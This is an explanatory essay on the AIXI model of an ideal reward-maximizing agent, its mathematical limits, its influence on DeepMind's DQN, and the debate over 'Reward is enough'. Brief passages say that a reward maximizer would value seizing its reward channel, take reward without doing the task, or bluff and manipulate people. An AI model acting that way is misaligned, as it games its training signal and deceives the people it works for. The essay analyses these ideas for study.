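# AIXI, reward maximization and what trained deep learning agents turned out to want

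## What AIXI computes and how a trained network differs

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal agent that can face any environment a computer could simulate and chooses every action to maximize its expected reward. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter described an early version, AIξ, in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence* (2000). He combined decision theory, which identifies the best action for an agent that knows the probabilities of all outcomes, with Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of induction, which supplies probabilities when the agent does not know them. No computer can run AIXI, so researchers study it as a limit. In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind treat it as the best available upper bound on how intelligent a machine could be, though they grant that the theory has not been the main driver of modern AI.

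Reward also plays a large part in training present AI systems. In reinforcement learning, developers score what a system does and adjust it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Some researchers have inferred that a capable enough system trained this way would pursue reward itself, as AIXI does. Others answer that such training can produce a system that does not pursue reward at all. The disagreement is hard to judge without knowing what AIXI computes, term by term, and what a trained network computes instead.

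### Actions, observations and rewards

Reinforcement learning divides the world into an agent and an environment that exchange signals in cycles. In cycle $k$, the agent takes an action $a_k$, such as moving a limb or a chess piece. The environment returns an observation $o_k$, such as a camera image, and a reward $r_k$, a single number. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) calls the observation and reward together a percept, so reward is something the agent perceives. Rewards can be rare. A chess-playing agent might receive +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every other moment.

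The history is the record of all actions and percepts so far. A policy is a rule that maps each history to the next action. The agent aims for a high total reward up to the horizon $m$, the last cycle that counts. For tasks with no natural end, designers usually discount rewards, multiplying later ones by smaller and smaller factors so that the total stays finite. As Genewein and colleagues point out, no discounting scheme is uniquely correct, so even for this ideal agent, someone has to decide how much the distant future matters.

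### The equation

In a survey of the theory, Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, wrote the simplest version of AIXI in one line:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \left[\, r_k + \cdots + r_m \,\right] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. $U$ is a universal Turing machine, an abstract computer that can run any program. Each program $q$ is a hypothesis about the environment that takes in actions and prints percepts. The last sum runs over every program that, given the actions $a_1 \ldots a_m$, prints exactly the percepts $o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m$. The early part of that sequence is the agent's actual past, and AIXI learns only by removing from the sum any program that would have printed a different past.

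Programs that survive do not count equally. $\ell(q)$ is the length of the program in bits, and its weight is $2^{-\ell(q)}$, so every additional bit halves the weight. A program ten bits longer than its rival gets about a thousandth as much. This is Solomonoff's prior. To see where the weights come from, suppose someone feeds the machine $U$ with coin flips in place of a program. A particular program of $\ell$ bits turns up with probability $2^{-\ell}$, and the probability that the output begins with a string $x$ is

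$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ begins with }x} 2^{-|p|}$$

where $|p|$ is again program length. Hutter's *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) describes the inner sum of the AIXI equation as this same distribution with actions added. The prior discards no hypothesis that fits the data and favours simple ones, and as a predictor it is extremely good. If a forecaster who knew the true probabilities would make $E$ errors, Leike and Hutter note, Solomonoff's method makes at most $E$ plus a number of the order of $\sqrt{E}$.

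The square bracket holds the objective, the sum of the rewards from now until the horizon. Maximizations and sums alternate to its left. At each future action, AIXI assumes that it will pick the best option available (the max). At each future percept, it averages over what the environment might return (the sum). A chess program similarly alternates between its own best move and the opponent's best reply, but AIXI averages over possible percepts instead of assuming an opponent. The order of the maximizations and sums matters because the agent will see each cycle's percept before it acts in the next cycle. Even with two actions and two percepts, ten cycles give $4^{10}$ possible futures, about a million, and the equation covers them all. The $\arg\max$ at the front then returns the action with the highest total.

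*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines AIXI more briefly, as the optimal policy for a weighted mixture of environments. No other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments with these weights, but some other agent may well do better in any one environment.

### A worked example

Suppose only two programs fit the history so far, one 2 bits long and the other 4 bits long. Their weights are 1/4 and 1/16. Dividing both by their sum gives 0.8 and 0.2 and doesn't change which action the agent chooses. The agent has one cycle left and can take action A or action B.

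| | Reward under the 2-bit program (weight 0.8) | Reward under the 4-bit program (weight 0.2) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Action B | 0 | 3 | 0.6 |
| Action B with a higher payoff | 0 | 5 | 1.0 |

If B's possible reward is 3, its expected reward is 0.6, less than the alternative's 0.8. If the possible reward is 5, B's expected reward rises to 1.0 and the agent chooses B, although it still considers B four times likelier to earn nothing. The two options tie when the possible reward is 4. AIXI can therefore choose an action that succeeds only under a hypothesis it considers improbable, provided that the hypothesis predicts a large enough reward.

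Learning starts to matter when there is a second cycle. Suppose B's reward is 3 again and a new action C gives 0.9 under both programs. With one cycle left, C is the best choice. With two, taking C twice earns 1.8 and doesn't help the agent learn which program is running. Action A earns only 0.8 on average in the first cycle, but it identifies the program, since a reward of 1 fits only the short program and a reward of 0 only the long one. The agent can then take A again for 1 if the program is short, or switch to B for 3 if it is long, which averages 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. The total is 2.2, so AIXI starts with A. The equation has no separate term for curiosity. AIXI explores when the information is worth more reward than the agent gives up to get it, and stops when it is sure enough of its environment.

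### Limits of the ideal

AIXI is uncomputable. The sum over programs has infinitely many terms, and no general method can tell which programs will ever print the given percepts. Hutter's survey called AIXI "limit-computable", meaning that a procedure could keep revising its answer and eventually settle on the right one, without ever signalling that it had. Leike and Hutter later proved that AIXI is not limit-computable by default. One reason is that two actions may have exactly the same value, and establishing such a tie is harder than approximating either value. An agent that only has to come within a small margin of the best value is limit-computable. Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003) showed that a bounded variant, AIXItl, is better than any other agent with the same limits on time $t$ and program length $l$. Its computation time grows as $t \cdot 2^l$. For programs of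 300 bits, which is less than 40 characters of text, $2^l$ exceeds $10^{90}$.

AIXI is also defined as separate from its environment, whereas a real machine is a physical part of the world it acts on. Wyeth and Hutter, in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons and has no reason to think that the game is simulating the player. AIXI is not computable but all its hypotheses are, so none of them contains AIXI, and it plans as though nothing in the world could overwrite its policy. One repair is to let the agent predict its own actions by the same rules as its percepts, but Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some sequences of actions this version never learns an environment that just repeats each action back. They do not know whether the agent would ever produce those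 sequences. They prefer to extend the class of hypotheses until it includes agents of AIXI's own kind.

The choice of the machine $U$ is the most damaging problem. Program length, and therefore the prior, depends on the programming language. This hardly matters for pure prediction, since changing the machine changes the number of errors only by a constant. Leike and Hutter's *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) showed that an agent that acts has no such guarantee.

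Their main construction, the "dogmatic prior", starts with any computable policy, such as always pressing the left button. They define an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows this policy but gives zero reward forever after the first departure, an outcome they call hell. They then choose a machine whose prior gives this environment a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary mixture of environments a weight of only ε/2, where ε is a small number such as 0.01. While the agent presses left, both hypotheses predict the same percepts, so no evidence counts against the threat of hell and its probability stays at $1/(1+ε)$, about 99 per cent. On a scale where rewards run from 0 to 1, departing from the policy has an expected value below 0.01. AIXI therefore keeps pressing left unless it expects almost no reward from doing so.

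The resulting behaviour can be very poor. In a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, AIXI with a suitable dogmatic prior gets only one bit in three right forever, which is worse than random guessing. A different construction, for agents with a finite lifetime, makes every action look equally good, so behaviour depends only on how the agent breaks ties. Leike and Hutter regard both machines as unnatural, but they found no criterion that rules them out. The bad machine is even close to a good one in one respect, since with ε at 0.01 it can run the good machine's programs using 7 extra bits. They concluded that AIXI is a "relative theory", with no remaining optimality result that is both substantial and independent of $U$.

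Too little exploration causes this problem, because an agent never collects data about actions it does not take. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that adding a good exploration method can ease it. Leike and Hutter are wary of this remedy, because an agent that explores enough to escape bad priors must take actions that it rates as very likely to be harmful or dangerous. The result complicates forecasting behaviour from AIXI, since two agents can both maximize expected reward, receive the same rewards for the same actions, and still act in opposite ways because they started with different priors.

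### What a trained network is

A neural network is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. A big language model has many billions of them. It takes text as input and outputs a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Training starts with mostly random weights. A procedure called gradient descent calculates which small change to each weight would improve the network's score on some measure, moves all the weights a little that way, and repeats this many times.

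Language models are usually trained in two phases. In pretraining, the network is trained to predict the next token in a huge body of text, without a reward. In reinforcement learning, which follows, the network attempts tasks and a grader gives each attempt a numerical score. The grader may be a set of unit tests (small programs that check whether code works), a second network that imitates human ratings, or an evaluation script. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the actions in high-scoring attempts more probable. Throughout, the network is the policy, which maps the system's observations to its next action.

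A model being trained on programming problems takes as input the problem statement and whatever it has written so far. It writes a program, the grader runs the tests, and the attempt gets a reward of 1 if they all pass. The training algorithm uses this reward to update the weights. The reward usually never appears in the model's input, and the next attempt begins with a fresh problem statement. After release, the weights normally stay fixed and there may be no reward at all, but the model still writes programs. AIXI could not do this, because without a reward in each percept, its equation has nothing to sum.

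### Where the two part

AIXI and a trained network differ in how they use reward. AIXI receives past rewards as evidence and chooses actions to obtain predicted ones. Because reward is a signal from outside, controlling the channel that carries it would serve AIXI as well as succeeding at the task. Training uses reward to adjust a network's weights, and the network need not have any access to that reward. In the worked example, suppose we train a network in the environment of the 2-bit program, where A gives a reward of 1 and B gives 0, until it reliably chooses A. We then fix its weights and move it to the environment of the 4-bit program. AIXI would try A once there, receive 0, and change to B. The network receives no reward signal and goes on choosing A unless something in its observations differs.

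A trained network can still have information about reward. Designers can feed it past rewards as an input. Even when they don't, a game may display the score on the screen, and a coding agent can often run tests and read the results. A language model may also have read about graders and training in its pretraining text. Whether a network uses this information has to be tested by experiment.

Another difference is that AIXI chooses actions by explicitly maximizing reward, which a trained network may not do. AIXI predicts the rewards that follow from each course of action and picks the course with the highest total. A network that has learned to choose A may contain no prediction of reward and no comparison of alternatives, only weights that make A probable. Training methods that adjust behaviour directly from reward in this way are model-free. Model-based methods learn to predict consequences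 and use those predictions to plan, which brings them closer to AIXI. However, even an ideal agent does not need to plan with a model of the environment. *A Model-Free Universal AI* defines an ideal agent that applies induction directly to the total reward that follows an action.

A network's lack of built-in search does not settle what it will do, as AI alignment researcher Alex Turner pointed out in the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, which concerns model-free methods. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. If training rewards an agent for eating pizza, a reward optimizer would take the reward and skip the pizza. The definition refers only to choices, so an agent could meet it without representing reward internally or searching. A network might also learn to plan internally,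 even though no one programmed it to. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how far reinforcement learning produces this kind of hidden decision-making in language models.

The two also differ in where the objective comes from. Hutter wrote the sum of rewards into AIXI's equation, but other quantities could be used instead. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) replaces the sum with a utility function over histories. The function has to satisfy a continuity condition so that a best policy exists, but the environment no longer needs to produce rewards. Such an agent might maximize the amount of green in its camera images, with later images counting for less, and it would learn and plan the same way AIXI does. AIXI's pursuit of reward is therefore an assumption of the theory, independent of the agent's intelligence.

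A trained network has no line stating its goal that anyone could read or edit. Developers write the reward function and the training algorithm, and the resulting weights hold the network's knowledge, skills and any aims it has, all mixed together. Two networks could earn identical scores throughout training and still behave differently in situations where earning reward and doing the task require different actions. AIXI's equation can't be used to predict which of the two a training run will produce.

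## From a definition of intelligence to DeepMind's research programme

AIXI reached DeepMind through Shane Legg, who co-founded the company after writing his doctoral thesis under Marcus Hutter at IDSIA, an AI institute near Lugano, Switzerland. Hutter had defined AIXI as an ideal agent, and Legg used the same mathematics to define a score for every possible agent, with AIXI's the highest.

### Intelligence as a score

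Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, surveyed the definitions of intelligence that psychologists and AI researchers had proposed and condensed them into one: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". To express this mathematically, they needed a way to tell an agent its goal. They used the method of animal trainers and gave the agent an extra input, the reward, which indicates how good its current situation is. Building the goal into the agent would have limited each agent to one goal, and explaining it in words would have excluded agents that don't understand language.

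An animal in training may want only treats, but its trainer can get it to do a trick or solve a puzzle by changing what earns a treat. Similarly, the agent in the definition always aims to get as much reward as possible, and the environment determines what earns it.

The score of an agent $\pi$, which Legg and Hutter call its universal intelligence, is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

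Here $\mu$ is an environment, and $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward the agent can expect in $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes $\mu$, and it determines the environment's weight, as program length does in AIXI's prior. The formula sums the agent's expected rewards over all these environments, giving simpler ones more weight.

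Suppose there were only three environments, with program lengths of 2, 3 and 10 bits. A chess specialist that earns 1 in the 10-bit environment and nothing elsewhere scores 1/1024, or about 0.001. A crude learner that earns 0.6 in each of the two simpler environments and nothing in the third scores 0.6 × (1/4 + 1/8) = 0.225. Legg and Hutter make a similar comparison, ranking IBM's chess computer Deep Blue below a program that keeps a table of how much reward followed each action and usually picks the action with the best record.

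AIXI has the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, but this isn't independent evidence that AIXI is intelligent. They derived the measure from an ordering of agents that Hutter had constructed to reflect AIXI's equations.

The weights are the most disputed part of the formula. Legg and Hutter justify them by Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation of the data. Intelligence tests reward the same preference: the expected continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a more complicated formula also fits those four numbers and gives 58 next. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the wide range of environments but rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the definition. Like AIXI's prior, the weights also depend on the programming language. Legg and Hutter expected this effect to be small for reasonable languages,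 but Leike and Hutter, in their work on bad priors, concluded that the measure is entirely subjective.

The formula scores any agent, whether a neural network or a person pressing buttons, only by the reward it collects. An agent with a high score must use reward as information, because the sum includes environments that look alike but reward opposite behaviour, though it need not aim at reward as an end. A network with fixed weights that never receives its reward as an input could not score near the top, however well it performs its training task.

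### Legg's thesis

In *Machine Super Intelligence*, Legg (2008) presented AIXI as a theoretical model of a superintelligent agent and asked whether it could be scaled down to something a computer can run. He wrote that attempts so far were "a mere shadow" of the theory. This was partly because, as he showed, a program that can learn to predict every computable sequence up to some level of complexity has to be roughly that complex itself. Beyond a moderate level of complexity, Gödel's incompleteness theorem also prevents mathematicians from proving which programs can do this. A short, elegant and provably general learning algorithm was therefore unlikely.

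One modest practical result came from temporal-difference learning, which estimates future reward and corrects each estimate using the next reward and the estimate that follows it. Hutter had derived a formula for the size of each correction, which engineers normally set by trial and error. Legg added the formula to Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the future reward of each action, and tested it in a small grid where wind pushes the agent off course. It did slightly better than a version of Q-learning that he had spent considerable time tuning by hand. Legg counted this among the efforts to scale AIXI down, although the method it improved was already a standard part of reinforcement learning.

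The final chapter discusses how people might develop intelligent machines by scaling AIXI down, copying the design of the neocortex (the part of the brain responsible for most perception, language and planning), or evolving agents in simulation. Legg suggested that the intelligence measure could guide evolution. Developers would start with trivial tasks and add harder ones, checking that the agents could still solve the earlier ones. He mentioned artificial neural networks as one of a dozen techniques that might suddenly improve and did not predict which approach would succeed.

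### The founding of DeepMind

By October 2009 Legg was a researcher at the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit at University College London. The announcement of a talk he gave that month, *machine super intelligence 31st october* (2009), lists Solomonoff induction, AIXI and MC-AIXI, which is a computable approximation of AIXI. The next topic is whether the brain offers any useful lessons for building an AI.

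The next year he founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis, a former chess prodigy and video game developer who had become a neuroscientist, and Mustafa Suleyman. According to McDowell (2026), Hassabis later recalled the pitch to investors as "Step one: Solve intelligence. Step two: Use it to solve everything else." The goal was general, and there was no mention of reward or any other method in the pitch.

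Legg kept working on the measure after DeepMind's founding. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) tried to turn it into a test that a computer could run. Legg gave DeepMind as his affiliation, and Joel Veness, then at the University of Alberta, had helped develop MC-AIXI. They argued that without a more precise definition of intelligence, researchers could not reliably measure progress towards general machines. Their approximation replaced the measure's infinite sum with an average over randomly generated programs, each acting as a small environment that gave rewards.

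### The Atari agent

DeepMind became widely known for an agent that played video games from the 1970s and 1980s. Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues described it in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) and described an improved version in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015). They called it a deep Q-network, or DQN, because it combined Q-learning with a neural network.

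The network's input is the last four screen images, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels in shades of grey. Using four images lets it detect motion. For every action the joystick allows, the network outputs one number, an estimate of the future reward if the agent takes that action now and plays as well as it can afterwards. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate and sometimes takes a random one to discover alternatives. The game then returns a new screen and any change in the score, which serves as the reward. Training moves the estimate for the chosen action towards the target

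$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

where $r$ is the reward that has just arrived, $s'$ is the new situation, and $Q(s', a')$ is the estimate for each action $a'$ available there. The discount $\gamma$ was 0.99. Suppose the network's estimate for firing was 2.0, the shot earned a reward of 1, and the best estimate on the next screen is 1.5. The target is 1 + 0.99 × 1.5 = 2.485, so gradient descent raises the estimate for firing slightly. Over millions of such corrections, the estimates come to reflect rewards that arrive many moves later.

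Training directly on consecutive screens tends to be unstable because they are so similar. The agent therefore stored up to a million past moves and trained on random samples of them. In the 2015 version, an older copy of the network calculated the targets, so they did not shift with every update.

The 2013 agent learned seven games, beating earlier learning methods on six and a human expert on three. The 2015 agent learned 49 games and reached at least 75 per cent of a professional tester's score on 29 of them. Mnih and colleagues used the same algorithm, network design and settings for every game but trained a new network from scratch each time. The "one agent" that could handle many environments was the learning procedure, since each finished network could play only the game it had learned. The Legg-Hutter measure therefore suits DQN only during training, while DQN is still adapting to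 reward.

The score was the agent's only guide to what it should do. Because games award points on very different scales, Mnih and colleagues simplified the score by counting every gain as +1 and every loss as −1, so a large bonus counted the same as a small one. The 2015 agent, DQN, scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge, where a player needs a long series of correct moves to earn the first points. DQN explored by acting at random, which almost never produced the whole series.

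DQN compares predicted rewards each time it acts, so it resembles AIXI more than a network that outputs only action probabilities does. Unlike AIXI, however, it does not simulate possible futures or weigh rival hypotheses about the game.

### How much came from AIXI

Several of the people behind DQN had ties to AIXI research. In his thesis, Legg thanked Daan Wierstra, who had read drafts of it, and Alex Graves, a colleague. Both later co-authored the two DQN papers. Veness helped create the Arcade Learning Environment, the software that made Atari games a standard test for general agents. He then joined DeepMind and was a co-author of the 2015 paper, as were Legg and Hassabis. Hutter joined DeepMind too, and the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Marcus Hutter* introduces him as a senior research scientist there. The influence also shows in the 2015 paper, which cites Legg and Hutter's article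 where it describes the goal of a single algorithm that can master many different tasks.

DQN's algorithm comes from an older line of work than AIXI. Richard Sutton set out temporal-difference learning in 1988, and Christopher Watkins introduced Q-learning in 1989, eleven years before Hutter's first paper on AIXI. In the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro combined temporal-difference learning with a neural network in a program that played backgammon at close to the level of the best humans. DQN uses neither Solomonoff's prior nor AIXI's planning, the two features that most clearly distinguish AIXI from other reinforcement learning.

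The focus on reward also predates AIXI. Legg and Hutter call their arrangement of agent, environment and reward "nothing new" and cite *Reinforcement Learning* (1998), the textbook by Sutton and Andrew Barto. Sutton later stated the underlying idea generally as the reward hypothesis, which holds that all goals and purposes can be understood as maximizing the expected sum of a single number received from outside. The hypothesis is about how to describe goals and does not imply that a system trained with reward will adopt reward as its goal.

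The idea that reward shapes behaviour goes back to studies of animal learning. In 1911 the psychologist Edward Thorndike proposed the law of effect, which holds that animals tend to repeat actions that had satisfying results. Mnih and colleagues opened their 2015 paper with reinforcement learning's roots in psychology and neuroscience. Hassabis was also a neuroscientist, and his doctoral research was on memory and the hippocampus, a brain region that replays recent experience during rest. The 2015 paper compares this replay with DQN's training on stored moves. The computer scientist Long-Ji Lin had already used the technique with learning programs in the early 1990s, so the comparison does not show that it came from neuroscience.

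AIXI's documented influence on DQN is mostly the goal of building one general agent and testing it in many environments. DQN uses reward much as AIXI does because both draw on earlier reinforcement learning. DeepMind could have built the same agent without AIXI, although it might have had less reason to test one algorithm on 49 games.

### Legg's later view

Google DeepMind's 2022 podcast episode with Legg, *The road to AGI*, includes in its further reading both his 2007 article with Hutter and "Reward is enough", a 2021 paper by other DeepMind researchers. Legg, however, suspects that reinforcement learning may have to be combined with other learning algorithms, according to TNW's *DeepMind*, an article about the company's podcast.

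Legg gave his fullest assessment of AIXI in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said the measure had clarified that intelligence means performing well across many domains, but he acknowledged that the choice of reference machine remained unresolved. He now preferred to use human intelligence as the standard. In Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), he defines minimal artificial general intelligence as an agent that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. To test for it, he would give a system a large set of such tasks, then let a team spend a month or two looking for one it fails. This test keeps the breadth of the 2007 measure but drops the simplicity weights and the requirement that every task give a reward.

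In the conversation with Patel, Legg also said that recent progress agreed well with his thesis. Large language models are very good at predicting sequences, and AIXI is a sequence predictor with search and a reward signal added. He therefore thought developers had already solved much of the problem and could build powerful agents by extending these models. On this account, prediction was the part of AIXI that best anticipated modern AI, and reward was added later. This interpretation was made in hindsight and does not show that AIXI led anyone to build language models.

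Legg's proposal for making such agents safe resembles AIXI's planning, but with a different objective. The system would consider its options, predict the consequences of each, and choose the most ethical. Patel objected that the hard part is making sure the system cares about the right consequences, which better planning does not solve. Legg agreed that developers would also have to tell the system which values to follow.

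## The claim that reward is enough for general intelligence

Legg suspects that reinforcement learning will need help from other learning algorithms. Four of his colleagues at DeepMind gave reward a much larger role. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes that intelligence, and all the abilities it involves, can be explained as a means of obtaining as much reward as possible. The four included Richard Sutton and the lead author, David Silver, who had worked on AlphaZero, a program that learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself.

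### One reward, many abilities

AI researchers have usually given each ability its own task, such as labelling photographs for perception or parsing sentences for language. Silver and colleagues suggest that a single reward could require all of these abilities. Their main example is a squirrel that acts to minimize its hunger. To do this well, it must recognize good nuts, handle them on branches in the wind, choose where to hide them, remember the hiding places and mislead other squirrels about them. A kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness must tell dirty dishes from clean ones and pick them up. It would do even better if it could predict mess from conversation and persuade young children to make less of it.

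An agent needs only the abilities that help it earn reward, so the argument depends on a complex environment. In Go, AlphaZero received a reward of 0 until the end of the game and then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. It became strong in openings, tactics and endgames, which programmers had previously treated as separate problems, but it didn't need language to win. Language is useful in the human world, where an agent that understands a warning can avoid harm and one that can negotiate may get more food. An agent can also earn more reward there by predicting and influencing people, and sometimes by bluffing.

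Silver and colleagues also expect an agent to develop each ability more fully by maximizing a single reward than by training on a separate task for that ability. A program trained on labelled photographs learns to tell crocodiles from logs, but an animal must also decide whether turning its head to check is worth the effort, and the consequences of a mistake depend on whether it is walking or swimming.

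The reward could be trivial. Silver and colleagues imagine an agent that receives +1 for each round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might have to understand tides, use vehicles, persuade people to help, or build a corporation. They conclude that many different rewards could lead to general intelligence, provided that the world is rich enough. This is a stronger claim than that designers can obtain any behaviour by rewarding it directly. It also differs from Sutton's older reward hypothesis, which concerns whether reward can express every goal, because it is about the abilities that arise while an agent pursues any one goal.

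"Reward is enough" cites Hutter's book on AIXI, without discussing AIXI by name, as an example of a "theoretical but incomputable" account of intelligence across all environments. It contrasts this with reinforcement learning, which it describes as a practical account of intelligence in a given environment. It also cites Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, which scores an agent over a whole set of environments, and proposes using a single complex environment instead. The agent in the paper has limited memory and must act in real time, so a lion can attack while the agent is still considering whether to run. The proposal therefore shares AIXI's objective, but not its unlimited computation or its average over all computable worlds.

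### Three claims that readers ran together

Readers have interpreted the title in at least three ways. The requirement claim is that any behaviour that maximizes reward in a rich environment must be intelligent. The training claim is that an agent that learns from reward in such an environment will become intelligent. The motivation claim is that the trained agent will aim at reward.

The requirement claim is the paper's main hypothesis. It is only about behaviour, and Silver and colleagues call it "agnostic to the nature of the agent". AIXI would satisfy it, and so would an impossibly large table listing the right action for every history.

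Silver and colleagues present the training claim more cautiously, as a conjecture. They do not guarantee how much experience an agent would need, and they acknowledge that learning will fail in some artificial environments. Their evidence comes from AlphaZero, agents that play Atari games, and robots that learned to grasp objects. They describe the environments in all these cases as far narrower than those animals face.

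"Reward is enough" does not argue that agents trained with reward are motivated by it, although some of its wording suggests this. For example, it describes the kitchen robot as having a "singular goal" of maximizing a reward signal. It also says that an observer may understand the squirrel's behaviour as maximizing reward, which could be true of an animal with no concept of reward. The paper leaves open whether a learning agent predicts reward and plans, or has its policy adjusted directly, and it notes that the agent's internal reward may differ from the designer's goal.

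Each claim could be true without the next. In Montezuma's Revenge, for example, a high score required skills that DQN's training failed to produce. Even if training succeeded, the motivation claim could still be false. A skilled pebble collector might want pebbles, the feeling of a full bag, or the +1 itself. These aims would produce the same behaviour as long as they coincided, so the agent's skill would not show which one it had.

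### Circularity and hidden assumptions

In TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence*, Herbert Roitblat objected that the claim that maximizing reward yields intelligence is circular. Silver and colleagues define intelligence as a flexible ability to achieve goals and measure success at those goals by reward, so the claim adds nothing to their definition. Roitblat compared it to a joke in Molière, where a student explains that opium makes people sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

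The objection is sound against the hypothesis in its most general form, but the examples contain claims that could be false. For instance, a squirrel would not need a good memory to avoid hunger in a forest where nuts were available all year. The substance of the hypothesis therefore lies in its claims about which abilities an agent needs in particular environments. Silver and colleagues support these claims with plausible stories but do not measure how much reward an agent would lose without each ability.

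Roitblat also doubts that every ability exists because something rewarded it. He borrows an example from the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin. The decorated triangular spaces between the arches of St Mark's in Venice are a by-product of using arches, though they look as if they were the purpose of the design. An ability could similarly be a by-product of a brain that evolved for something else.

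His other main objection is about what designers supply before the system receives any reward. AlphaZero's designers gave it the rules, a network that takes a board position and returns move probabilities, and a method for searching through future moves. It didn't have to learn that it was playing a game or that players take turns. Roitblat argues that reward only selects among the available actions. For example, a mouse placed in a cave doesn't learn to fly and navigate by sonar like a bat.

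A reader of the article replied that survival and reproduction shaped the learning mechanisms that animals inherit, so reward may also explain what animals start with. Silver and colleagues also allow for innate knowledge, writing that a newborn gazelle may need to run from a lion before it has had any chance to learn. Roitblat's point still weakens AlphaZero as evidence for the training claim, since AlphaZero's success came from reward combined with a large amount of human design.

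### Whether one signal can train a whole mind

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes made a more specific objection in *Reward Is Not Enough* (2021). He considers how to reward a young songbird whose brain can already judge how good a song sounds. To teach the bird to sing better, the reward should be higher when the song sounds better. But the bird must also decide whether to practise or look for food, and for that decision practice should be more rewarding when the song sounds worse, because that is when the bird needs it most. Rewarding improvement instead doesn't solve the problem, because a bird that improved slowly would give up. Byrnes says real birds solve it by sending different signals to different parts of the brain.

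A commenter on *reward is not enough* replied that a sufficiently capable bird would need only the first signal. If it earned 1 unit of reward in its first minute of singing and 2 in its second, it might guess that the trend would continue, and keep practising to find out. AIXI explores for the same reason. But Byrnes's objection was about what is feasible, and a real bird has neither AIXI's computing power nor unlimited time. The commenter later withdrew most of the argument and agreed that a perfect reward signal might be enough in principle but not in practice.

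Byrnes's other example is a man called Ned, whose entire brain learns from a single signal. Ned goes camping, hears a scuttling sound, opens his eyes and sees a huge spider running towards him. The learning rule changes every part of his brain to make such a bad experience less likely. Camping becomes less appealing, as intended. But Ned also becomes less likely to open his eyes when he hears scuttling, and his visual system becomes less likely to recognize a spider. Byrnes argues that brains avoid this by training much of their perception by prediction and keeping it separate from the main reward signal.

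Even AIXI, an idealized mathematical model of a reward maximizer, separates beliefs from choices in the same way. It forms its beliefs through prediction, and a hypothesis gains no weight for predicting more reward. The predicted reward matters only when AIXI compares actions.

Byrnes also complains that Silver and colleagues blur evolution with learning within a lifetime. If evolution counts as maximizing a reward for reproduction, then reward was obviously enough, because it produced humans. But Byrnes considers it mostly false that one reward signal trains an animal's brain during its life. He anticipates the reply that a system with several kinds of learning would still be a reinforcement learning system, only a more sophisticated one.

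In "Reward Is Enough", Silver and colleagues write that an effective agent may use signals other than reward, predict its observations, and divide its task into parts such as learning a model of the world. On this reading, the whole agent is judged by how well it maximizes reward, but its parts can be trained on other signals. If so, Byrnes's examples do little to weaken the hypothesis. They are evidence against a simpler recipe that the title suggests, in which developers choose one reward, train everything on it and expect intelligence to result.

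### What a single number can express

Reward in reinforcement learning is a single number, or scalar. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) argue that intelligent agents need a vector, a list with a separate number for each objective. They accept that a scalar is enough for some abilities, including learning and imitation. They doubt that it can account for the full complexity of human language, since a speaker may want to persuade someone and also keep that person's trust.

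Designers often combine several objectives into one by giving each a weight and adding them up. This can rule out good compromises. Suppose a self-driving taxi has three possible plans. One scores 10 for speed and 0 for safety, another scores 0 for speed and 10 for safety, and a balanced plan scores 4 on both. If the weights add up to 1, the balanced plan always totals 4, while at least one of the extreme plans totals 5 or more. No choice of weights selects the balanced plan, even if the designer wants the lower of the two scores to be as high as possible, which would make the balanced plan the best one.

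The problem in this example is the weighted sum. A designer could get the balanced plan from a single number by rewarding the taxi with the lower of its two scores. Strict priorities are harder to express as a single number, and Vamplew and colleagues point out that a scalar cannot represent some of them, such as a rule that no gain in speed can justify even the smallest loss of safety.

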